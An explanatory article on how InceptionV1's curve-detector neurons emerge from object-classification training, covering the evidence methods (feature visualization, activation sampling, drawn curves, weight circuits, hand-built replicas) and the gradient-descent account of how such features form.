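# How Neural Networks Form Meaningful Features Without Being Trained to Form Them

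## Why curve detectors in an object classifier are surprising

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a program that names the object in a photograph. A team mostly from Google trained it in 2014 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training rewarded only choosing the right name from a list of 1,000, including "abacus", "beagle" and "teapot", and nobody had marked curves in the photographs. Yet ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to curved lines. Each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and together the ten cover nearly the full circle of orientations. Colour and brightness have little effect on their responses.

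Training on one task leaves many networks with internal features that match things people have words for, though nobody asked for those features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from OpenAI, also describes neurons in InceptionV1 that detect floppy ears and others that detect places where fine detail meets blur. It reports curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network the team had examined carefully. Much of the hope for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, depends on such features being common. If ordinary training produces parts that people can name, people can learn how a network works by studying those parts.

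### What the network computes, and how training changes it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic part, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and puts out the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big).$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. The step that replaces negative totals with zero is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Without ReLU or another nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

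Most of InceptionV1's layers are convolutional. Each neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and at each position it takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, such as five positions by five. "Neuron" here means a whole channel, which has one set of weights and a grid of activations that shows where in the photograph its pattern occurs. The first layer takes pixels as input, and every later layer takes the activations of earlier ones.

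*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, which was entered in a competition as GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers with weights and a ReLU after every convolution. Its curve detectors are in block 3b, which ends at the seventh of these layers and outputs 480 channels on a 28 by 28 grid. Fifteen more layers with weights follow before the network outputs object names. The whole network has around 10,000 neurons, according to *Distill*, the online journal that published *Zoom In* and its sequels.

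The last layer gives each of the 1,000 names a score $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the right name for a photograph is number $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y ,$$

which is close to zero when the right name gets a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if the weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

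$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Szegedy and colleagues used the stochastic version, which estimates the slope from a few photographs at a time, on a training set of about 1.2 million.

### No label and no loss term concerns curves

The puzzle depends on this being literally true, so the labels and the loss deserve a closer look. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain how the 1,281,167 training photographs got their labels. The organisers collected candidates from image search engines, showed them to paid online workers next to a definition of the category, and asked whether the object was there. Each photograph ended up with exactly one label. The list includes 120 breeds of dog, an analog clock and a crate, and the nearest it comes to a curve is probably "coil".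 (Wheels are a murkier case for this reason. "Car wheel" is one of the 1,000 names, so a wheel detector may owe something to a label, and "fur coat" is on the list as well.)

The loss has a complication. Szegedy and colleagues were concerned about whether the gradient would get back through so many layers effectively, so during training they attached two small extra classifiers to the middle of the network, at blocks 4a and 4d, and added their losses at a discount:

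$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{output}} + 0.3\,L_{4a} + 0.3\,L_{4d}.$$

The extra classifiers do provide a more direct training signal to the middle of the network, and one is attached to block 4a, right after the block with the curve detectors. But both predict the same 1,000 names as the main classifier, so training favors any activations that help to tell a beagle from a teapot, however they do so.

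An explicit incentive is a term in the training objective, or a label, that directly rewards a given inner feature. InceptionV1 was trained without one for curve detectors, although researchers can add such terms. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which the same researchers added a term to the loss that penalised neurons for responding differently to different classes of image. That term was an explicit incentive acting on inner neurons, though a negative one, and InceptionV1's loss has no term like it.

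An indirect incentive is the gradient a feature receives because it helps lower the loss at the output. Curve detectors presumably received a lot of it, since clocks, cups and wheels have round outlines, and a network with a neuron for round outlines is more likely to classify them correctly.

Curves are useful to a vision system, so we would expect an object classifier to detect them in some form. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the same Distill series, calls curve detectors a pretty natural feature for a vision system and notes that researchers had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. It is harder to explain why individual neurons in the classifier detect curves. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the network outputs at the end and, during training, at the two extra classifiers. Information about curves could have been spread across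 all 480 channels of block 3b in a mixture that no person could name, and the loss would have been the same as long as those probabilities were the same. The network therefore had no explicit incentive to form neurons with describable functions.

### Features and directions

Olah and colleagues supply a glossary that makes this easier to state. A *feature* is a scalar function of the input, in other words a rule that assigns one number to each image or image patch. A *direction* is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer,

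$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, a_j(x),$$

where the $a_j(x)$ are the activations for input $x$ and the $v_j$ are fixed coefficients. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. A *meaningful feature* is one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. It may be noisy or imperfect and still count. (The definition sets no limit on how long the articulation may be, which leaves some room for argument.)

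Directions matter because some features have no neuron of their own. The ten curve neurons in block 3b leave gaps at certain orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Several of these directions were curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered, so examining the block one neuron at a time would have missed them.

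### Three claims of rising strength

People cite neurons like these in support of much larger conclusions, and three claims in particular tend to run together:

- A. People can decode meaningful properties from a network's activations.
- B. Single neurons or directions track such properties, and the network uses them.
- C. After ordinary training, people can understand nearly everything the network computes in such terms.

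The usual test for claim A is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property $y$ from a layer's activations $h$, in the simplest case as $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, classes a successful probe as coarse, correlational evidence. The pixels already contain every curve in the photograph, so a powerful enough decoder could find the curves without the network. A linear probe is a stricter test because the property must be available as a weighted sum of the activations. But the researcher chose the property and trained the probe, and the network's later layers may not use that property.

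How accurately a probe can decode information from a layer doesn't reliably show whether the network uses that layer's activations to produce its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images and keep a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations in the objects' tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens with high accuracy, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a similar example from people. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

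Claim B therefore needs evidence that the activations carry information about the property, and evidence that the system uses that information to perform its task. Harding makes these separate criteria in a 2023 paper, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses.

The evidence on whether networks rely on class-selective units was mixed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in convolutional networks for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, silencing channels whose responses differed strongly between image classes did no more harm than silencing unselective ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that some single neurons did matter, and more than random directions in the same layer, though the difference in overall accuracy was small.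 Leavitt and Morcos then penalized class selectivity and showed that networks could largely do without it, and sometimes performed better.

This may be weak evidence about curves, because a curve detector should respond to clocks and teacups alike and so would probably score low on class selectivity to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos sketch a more relevant experiment. Researchers would silence the neurons selective for curves and test whether accuracy falls on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons were. They would then silence directions that combine several neurons and compare the loss of accuracy.

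Claim C is far more ambitious. Even perfect evidence about all ten curve neurons would cover only about one neuron in a thousand. Those ten are not a random sample either, because people study neurons they have some hope of understanding. InceptionV1 also contains neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Representation biases* (2025) gives another reason the sample may mislead. Simple linear features are easy to find and do play a causal role in behaviour, but other features that matter can be hard to detect without already knowing what to look for. If claim C held for a network, claims A and B would hold for a great many of its features, but evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

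### The disagreement of 2020

When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, researchers disagreed about whether neural networks consist of meaningful features. According to the essay, many took it almost for granted that networks contain meaningful neurons. The founding descriptions of deep learning had presented it as a hierarchy in which each layer builds more abstract features from those below, and a small literature reported neurons that fitted this description. Others were deeply sceptical, suspecting that networks mostly track texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to notice, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken.

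Some experiments supported the sceptics. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered images to change their low-level statistics while preserving their content, and found performance gaps of up to 28% between the resulting test sets. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that standard image datasets contain many features that predict the label very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

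A network can evidently reach high accuracy on ImageNet with hardly any access to large curves, and this is the result hardest to reconcile with the view that the task simply required curve detectors. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that adds up evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ignores where the patches lie. Its top five guesses included the right name 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a single InceptionV1 tested on one crop per image, though the comparison is loose because the patch network builds on a later design. InceptionV1's curve detectors in block 3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and such a curve bows by little more than two pixels across a window 33 pixels wide.

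None of this rules out a curve-detecting neuron that later layers use. It does count against claim C, because if a network relies partly on patterns nobody can name, people can't understand it almost completely. Some of the disagreement was also about words. Olah and colleagues remark that people lacked clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector, and that press reports had overstated the views in nuanced papers. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. That is close to claim C, and the essay supports it with a handful of examples chosen as illustrations.

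Curve detectors were a good test case for the dispute over whether individual neurons detect meaningful features. Nearly everyone accepted that networks learn edge detectors in their first layer, but many doubted the reports of neurons for ears or faces. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can produce them at any orientation and radius and measure how strongly a neuron responds to each.

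## How a neuron is shown to detect curves

The easiest fact to establish about the ten curve neurons is that when one of them has a high activation, that part of the photograph almost always contains a curve. This is a correlation, and calling the neurons curve detectors implies much more, which the OpenAI team that studied them split into four claims. *Causality* is the claim that the curve itself raises the activation, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. *Generality* is the claim that the neuron responds to many sorts of curve, whether tight or gentle, light or dark, smooth or textured. *Purity* is the claim that the neuron has no second function, such as also responding to car fronts. *Family* is the claim that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

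Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for these claims in *Zoom In*. The first four come from measuring the neuron's response to different images: images built to excite it, photographs that happen to excite it, drawn curves, and rotated photographs. The other three come from reading the weights to find out how the network builds the neuron, how later layers use it, and whether a person can rebuild it by hand. All seven can be used for features other than curves, and several are old methods from the study of animal vision. Some of the tests take a lot of manual work, so the team ran those on a single neuron, number 379 in block 3b, written 3b:379.

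### Images built to excite a neuron

Feature visualization works like training, except that the weights stay the same and the image changes. A researcher starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation $a$ would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels of the image $x$ a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}.$$

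After many such steps, the noise becomes an image that strongly activates the neuron. For the curve neurons, the image reliably shows curves.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains why generating a picture from noise can be better than searching through photographs. A clock's round rim, hands and numerals nearly always appear together, so a neuron that responds to photographs of clocks might be responding to any of them. A procedure that starts from noise adds only what raises the neuron's activation, which is why *Zoom In* counts the resulting pictures as evidence of causality.

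Without constraints on the image, the procedure produces static and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in real photographs. Researchers may therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses genuine edges. They may also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A second model that has learned what photographs look like provides a stronger constraint. Stronger constraints make the picture more natural, but they also make it harder to tell whether something in it came from the neuron or from the constraint. This problem seems manageable for curve neurons, because a constraint that is the same for all ten neurons can't explain why each one yields a curve at its own orientation.

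A single picture may also show only one of several things that excite a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of a neuron in block 4a whose picture contained eyes and downward-curving edges, much like the top of a dog's head. They then generated several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. For picture $m$, let $G^{(m)}_{ij} = \sum_{p} a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$ record how strongly channels $i$ and $j$ are active at the same positions $p$. The extra term is

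$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \cos\!\big(G^{(m)}, G^{(n)}\big),$$

which is highest when the pictures activate different combinations of channels. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. (One of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with a texture and colour rather like dog fur.) The same term also brings out the mixture in the neuron for cat faces and car fronts.

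When the OpenAI team added a diversity term while optimizing images to activate the curve neurons, every image still showed curves. This is good evidence that no other kind of stimulus activates these neurons about as strongly as curves do. The method could still miss a stimulus that activates them much more weakly, because it optimizes for high activations.

There is a more general reason to distrust images of a neuron's extremes. Someone who knows only the images that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, can guess the halfway value for any other image and be wrong by at most half the range. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved that no other rule guarantees a smaller error, even if the person also knows that the function is a neural network. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that trained neurons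 behave erratically between their extremes, but it does mean that researchers have to measure a neuron's responses to other images.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested InceptionV1 itself by making visualizations for neurons in the last layer, where each neuron stands for one object name, and feeding them back through the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, a "cat" visualization and photographs of cats produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of unrelated classes. The curve neurons are much closer to the input, so this result about the last layer doesn't directly apply to them. Still, Geirhos and colleagues seem right to advise, based on this result, that researchers use feature visualization to form a guess about a neuron and then confirm the guess in some other way.

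In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn about a neuron from pictures that strongly excite it. Participants saw such pictures for an InceptionV1 neuron and then chose which of two new photographs would excite it too, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% of the time after seeing photographs.

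In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested causal understanding more directly. They took a photograph that excited a neuron, made two copies with a different square patch covered in each, and asked people which copy would excite the neuron more. People who understood what caused the activation should be able to tell. Accuracy was 60% with no reference pictures, 68% with feature visualizations, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives.

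These experiments weaken the case for using feature visualization to show people what causes a neuron to activate. They provide less evidence about whether curves activate curve neurons. Each block of InceptionV1 runs convolutions of several sizes in parallel branches. Zimmermann and colleagues took their neurons from the 3 by 3 and pooling branches, but Gorton notes that the curve detectors in block 3b are concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch.

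### Photographs across the whole range of activation

If the extremes are not enough, researchers can look at what the neuron does the rest of the time. A neuron *fires* when its activation is above zero. Before ReLU, the total in 3b:379 averages about −200 over the dataset, so ReLU usually sets it to zero, and the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases. Among those cases, the frequency of activations falls roughly exponentially with their size, so large ones are very rare.

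The team sampled image patches at random from every level of this range, including the negative totals that ReLU hides. The patches with the highest activations contained curves like those in the neuron's visualization. Patches with weak activations contained imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly misaligned, or otherwise flawed. Patches near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees off. The neuron's response therefore falls gradually as the curve gets worse, which is much stronger evidence that it detects curves than a handful of good top examples. Gorton similarly samples photographs from ten equal intervals of activation, because the top examples alone can give a false impression of a clear meaning.

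Many of the photograph patches that excite 3b:379 most show clocks, and because the activation is a single number, the team couldn't tell from it which part of a clock was responsible. To find out, they used *attribution*, which divides the activation among the neuron's inputs. If the activation is $b + \sum_i w_i a_i$, then neuron $i$ in the previous block contributed $w_i a_i$. For each photograph, the team then generated a picture that would excite the main contributors in the same positions. These pictures traced the curves in the photographs.

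Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also compared the neuron's activations with his own judgement. Without seeing the activations, he sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves close to the preferred orientation that crossed most of the patch, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and opposing curves more than 45 degrees off. The team had drawn a fixed number of images at random from each band of 100 units of activation, so rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. The four groups fell into clearly separate ranges of activation.

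Many images that made the neuron fire carried neither of the two curve labels. The team looked at the attribution pictures for these images and found subtle curves in many of them. After staring at hundreds of similar arcs, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether a faint curve was really there. He could plausibly have missed some curves when labelling, but the attribution pictures aren't independent evidence that he did. The main contributors to 3b:379 are detectors of lines and small curves, so a picture that activates them will tend to look curved whatever was in the photograph. A second person labelling the same images would have been a better check.

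#### Why the team measured expected activation

A detector is usually scored on precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it detects. The team declined to give a precision–recall curve for 3b:379 because of a problem with recall. The neuron is silent in about 89% of cases, and clear curves are rare, so even a small rate of labelling error among the silent cases can dominate the recall estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron fires strongly in 1 case in 1,000 and that the labeller wrongly marks 1 in 100 silent cases as a curve. These false misses would outnumber the strong responses by almost nine to one, and the neuron would appear to miss most curves, mostly because of labelling errors.

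They used contribution to expected value instead. Divide the activation range into bands. If band $k$ has typical activation $a_k$, occurs with frequency $p_k$, and contains a share $c_k$ of curves and imperfect curves, then curves supply the fraction

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k\, p_k\, c_k}{\sum_k a_k\, p_k}$$

of the neuron's average activation. For 3b:379 the figure was 55%.

This seems a fair measure of what the rest of the network receives. A later neuron multiplies the activation by a fixed weight, so an activation of 400 changes the later neuron's total four times as much as an activation of 100, and an activation of zero doesn't change it. Some later steps keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, which would make strong responses matter even more than this measure indicates.

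But a curve that doesn't activate the neuron adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. The 55% therefore doesn't measure how many curves the neuron misses, and is more like a precision score that gives extra weight to strong responses. It is also rather weak evidence of purity, since the other 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may well be right, but the labels alone don't establish it.

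### Drawn curves, angles and rotated photographs

To avoid labelling errors, the researchers drew the curves themselves. They generated simple images of arcs, varied the orientation and curvature in small steps, and recorded each neuron's response. Drawings that matched a neuron's orientation and curvature raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Activations have a long tail, so this is less unusual than it would be for a normally distributed quantity, but it is still a very large response. The drawings contained no clock hands, fur or background, which rules out most of the things that accompany curves in photographs as causes of the response. Of all the tests, this one probably gives the best evidence that the curves themselves cause the neurons to activate.

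The neurons kept responding when the team changed the colours of the drawings and filled in the shapes, although *Zoom In* records that they respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They also tolerated a wide range of radii. They respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, as one might expect if a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius.

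The charts had a triangular shape, with tighter curves exciting the neuron over a wider range of orientations. This is because a tighter arc turns through more orientations within the neuron's window, and a full circle contains all of them.

The triangles also contained thin wisps, which are more troubling. In places, a change in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the curve detectors fragile, and found the same fault in edge detectors as early as the second layer. If varying two properties of a drawing can cause such jumps, adjusting thousands of pixels independently could presumably cause worse ones. So the detectors' generality holds for most curves, with exceptions scattered at a very fine scale.

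The team also tested whether the neurons respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. They couldn't test every shape, so they chose angles as the hardest plausible alternative to rule out, and varied each angle's orientation and sharpness. The neuron responded when either side of the angle ran along the tangent of its preferred curve. It responded most strongly when both sides did, which is when the angle most resembled that curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages until the angle became an arc, and the peak response rose at every stage. An angle therefore excites the neuron to the extent that it approximates a curve. This is evidence that the neuron detects curves rather than angles, but it doesn't rule out responses to shapes the team didn't test.

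For the family claim, the team took photographs that excited one curve neuron, rotated them, and recorded all the neurons at each step. Each neuron's response formed a smooth hump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's grew. This shows that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, which separate studies of ten neurons could only suggest. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express the pattern with a definition from group theory. If $g$ is a rotation and $f(x)$ is the list of the ten activations, then approximately

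$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x),$$

where $g$ on the right means moving each activation to the neuron for the rotated orientation. Rotating the image has the same effect as reshuffling the neurons.

The ten neurons in the family only roughly cover the full 360 degrees, although *Zoom In* describes them as covering all of it. A circular plot of the responses in block 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team pointed out that some other neurons in the block respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill these gaps. The directions that Gorton found also fill them.

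### How the weights build a curve detector

All the tests so far measure how the neuron responds to inputs, and even extensive testing might miss a rare stimulus that makes it fire. The weights provide a different kind of evidence, because any stimulus that makes the neuron fire must act through them.

The first layer consists largely of Gabor filters, small patterns of light and dark stripes that respond to an edge at one orientation. A Gabor filter's response depends on the edge's exact position and on which side is dark. Neurons in the second layer add up the responses of filters for the same orientation, including pairs with light and dark swapped, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. The third layer combines these responses across neighbouring positions to detect lines and very small curves. Block 3a contains detectors for larger curves, and block 3b builds its curve detectors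 mainly from the curve and line detectors in 3a.

That last step is the one Olah and colleagues examine most closely in *Zoom In*. Before ReLU, the total for a curve neuron of orientation $\theta$ at position $p$ is approximately

$$z_\theta(p) = b_\theta + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_{\theta i}(\delta)\, a_i(p + \delta),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in block 3a and $\delta$ runs over the 25 positions of a 5 by 5 window. For each pair of neurons, then, the weights form a small grid that a person can look at as a picture.

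When the earlier neuron detects curves of the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. When it detects curves of the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. Orientations in between give intermediate patterns. For instance, if the earlier neuron detects curves that are rotated slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better.

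When the window falls on the rim of a clock, each short stretch of the rim looks like a small curve lying along the tangent, so the early curve detectors for about that orientation fire all along the rim. The weights at these positions are positive, so the contributions add up to a high total. If the rim bends the opposite way, detectors for the opposite orientation fire instead, and their negative weights push the total below zero, so ReLU sets the output to zero. This would also explain why the curve detectors in 3a still respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, an effect the team calls an echo, while those in 3b do not.

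The grids of weights rotate with the orientation of the neuron they feed. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* illustrates this with four curve detectors oriented 90 degrees apart. Each is excited by its counterpart in the earlier block and inhibited by the opposite one. The pattern of weights is the same for all four, except for the rotation. Such a regular arrangement would be unlikely if the neurons did something unrelated to curves. However, the researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see, and they warn that any one neuron in a family may be wired slightly differently.

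#### What the diagram leaves out

These diagrams show the weights of two convolutions multiplied together, leaving out the ReLU between them. In the network's 5 by 5 branch, the first convolution reduces the channels of 3a to a smaller number, the ReLU follows, and then comes the 5 by 5 convolution. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where this sort of shortcut misleads. Some neurons in block 3b detect boundaries between fine texture and blur, whichever side the texture is on. Fine texture excites or inhibits these neurons depending on where it is. When the researchers multiplied the weights across two layers, the two effects cancelled, and fine texture appeared not to matter. This cancellation is less likely to affect the curve detectors, because they respond to one orientation and not its opposite, but their diagrams are still approximate.

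A larger omission is the many small weights. Researchers generally examine only the strongest connections, and Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much the small weights explain. *Zoom In* reports nothing in the circuit that suggests a second cause of firing, but adds that the role of many smaller weights isn't understood. Each of these may have little effect, but their combined effect could matter.

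Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, turned this into something measurable. They asked how many connections one can delete before a neuron stops behaving like itself. For each kernel, meaning the grid of weights between two channels, they computed a score from its activations and from the gradient of the target neuron with respect to them:

$$S = \operatorname{mean}\left|\, a\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} \right|.$$

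They kept the kernels with the highest scores, set the others to zero without retraining, and compared the neuron's activations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs before and after. They tested randomly chosen neurons in four kinds of network, including Inception. One neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, depended on 12,864 kernels, but keeping just 13 of them closely reproduced its activations.

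That is encouraging for small circuit diagrams, but neurons varied a great deal, and some degraded quickly as the pruning went on. Choosing connections by gradient-based scores also preserved the neurons better than keeping the largest weights. A large weight from a channel that is almost always inactive has little effect, so circuit researchers, who usually pick out the largest weights, may miss the most important connections. The circuit for 3b's curve detectors would be more convincing with a measurement of how much of their behaviour the main connections reproduce.

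The weights leading out of the curve neurons are also evidence that they detect curves. Neurons in block 4a combine the curve neurons' outputs into detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. A circle detector responds to curves arranged around a centre and bending around it, while an evolute detector responds to curves that face away from the centre. The network's later layers therefore use the activations as we would expect if the neurons detected curves, which no test on a neuron's inputs can show. However, none of the seven arguments includes the silencing experiment on round objects that Leavitt and Morcos sketched.

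### Curve neurons set by hand

If the account of the circuit is right, a person should be able to use it to build a curve detector without training a network. Olah and Cammarata did this by setting every weight of a small network by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared how this network's neurons and InceptionV1's responded to the same drawn curves. The hand-built neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

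This is a demanding test of a description, because a vague account of lines combining into curves doesn't determine most of the numbers one has to write down. The success shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce curve detection of about this kind.

Close agreement between InceptionV1 and the hand-set network on drawn arcs can't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else. Two networks may respond alike to drawings and differ on photographs, which contain textures, shadows and clutter that the drawings lack. The hand-set network also leaves out the small unexplained weights, so the agreement suggests that those weights matter little for drawings. If they have a rare second function, it would show up on other images. The same people also interpreted the circuit, rebuilt it and judged the match, although others can judge it from the published comparison.

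### Combing, and the rims of cups

Curve neurons respond a little more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, an effect the researchers call *combing*. It appears in the feature visualizations of many networks, including ones trained to recognise places. Combing remains unexplained, though the researchers had several ideas about its cause and did not clearly favour any of them. It may reflect the curves that matter in photographs, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim. It might give a curve stronger contrast with its surroundings. It could also be a useless by-product of a convenient way to wire the detector.

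The team's remaining suggestion is that combing lets later layers use curve neurons to help detect fur. If so, the neurons have a modest second function, and the claim that they detect only curves needs qualifying. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire and that each neuron responds to its own orientations. They don't claim to have excluded other stimuli, but conclude that any must be rare or have a weaker effect.

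Further measurement might not settle what a neuron in the next block, 4a:406, detects. On drawn curves, it responds to upward-facing curves but also at two other angles, so it looks like an impure curve detector. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle. A rim seen that way is an ellipse, with curves facing in more than one direction, so the extra responses make sense as responses to other parts of the same rim. This makes 4a:406 a fairly clean detector of cup rims, though a flawed detector of curves. The OpenAI team preferred to describe it as a rim detector, but they offered it as an example of how subjective such labels can be. They saw block 4a as the place where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects in the world, so researchers have to use their judgement when naming neurons there.

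## How classification errors shape an inner neuron

The grids of weights that feed the curve neurons in block 3b started as random numbers. Gradient descent arranged them into curves, although each training photograph was labeled only with an object name. The chain rule gives the effect of any weight in the network on the loss at the output. Training uses this to adjust the weights of hidden neurons too, which changes the inputs they respond to.

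### From the label back to a hidden neuron

Differentiating the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to one of the scores $z_k$ that go into the softmax gives a simple result:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = e_k, \qquad e_k = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } k = y,\\ -p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The prediction error $e_k$ for name $k$ is the target (1 for the right name, 0 for the rest) minus the network's output. Suppose a photograph shows a car wheel, and the network gives "car wheel" a probability of 0.01 and "crate" 0.05. The errors are 0.99 and −0.05, so the loss falls if the wheel score rises or the crate score drops.

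Now take neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer. It adds $v_{kj}a_j$ to score $k$, where $a_j$ is its activation and $v_{kj}$ is an outgoing weight. If its activation on input $x$ rises slightly, the loss falls at the rate

$$s_j(x) = \sum_k v_{kj}\, e_k(x).$$

We call $s_j(x)$ the neuron's credit for that input. It is positive when firing more strongly would reduce the prediction error. Credit depends on both the errors and the neuron's outgoing weights. When the network fails to recognise a wheel, for example, credit is positive for a neuron that raises the wheel score and negative for one that lowers it.

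The last step goes from the activation to the neuron's own weights. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations that the neuron takes in and $w_j$ is its list of weights, gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, s_j(x)\; \mathbf{1}[a_j(x) > 0]\; h(x)\, \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the training photographs and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it does not. Every photograph on which the neuron fires therefore adds its own input pattern to the weights, multiplied by the credit. The weights move toward inputs on which firing would help and away from inputs on which it does harm. Photographs on which the neuron is silent don't change it.

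Training on a label such as "car wheel" can reinforce a curve detector. Suppose a neuron receives positive credit on photographs of wheels, clocks and cups. The photographs differ in spokes, numerals and handles, so those patterns partly cancel in the average, while the round outlines add up. None of the labels refers to curves, but curves are a large part of what the credited photographs have in common.

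Neurons in earlier layers affect the scores only through the neurons they feed, so their credit is a weighted sum of the credit in the next layer:

$$s_j(x) = \sum_k v_{kj}\; \mathbf{1}[a_k(x) > 0]\; s_k(x),$$

where $k$ now runs over the neurons of that next layer. Computing these sums backward from the output is called backpropagation. For example, a curve neuron in block 3b gets credit on a photograph of a clock only by way of neurons in block 4a that fire on that clock, such as circle detectors.

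In a convolutional layer, the update also adds up over positions $p$. For the weight on an earlier neuron $i$ at offset $\delta$,

$$\Delta w_{ji}(\delta) = \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_p s_j(p)\; \mathbf{1}[a_j(p)>0]\; a_i(p+\delta).$$

The weight grows if neuron $i$ tends to be active at that offset from the places where neuron $j$ receives credit. If those places lie on the rims of round objects, detectors of short tangent lines are active along an arc, and the positive weights should form the same arc. Olah and colleagues found this pattern in the weights between blocks 3a and 3b.

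### Four objects and one neuron

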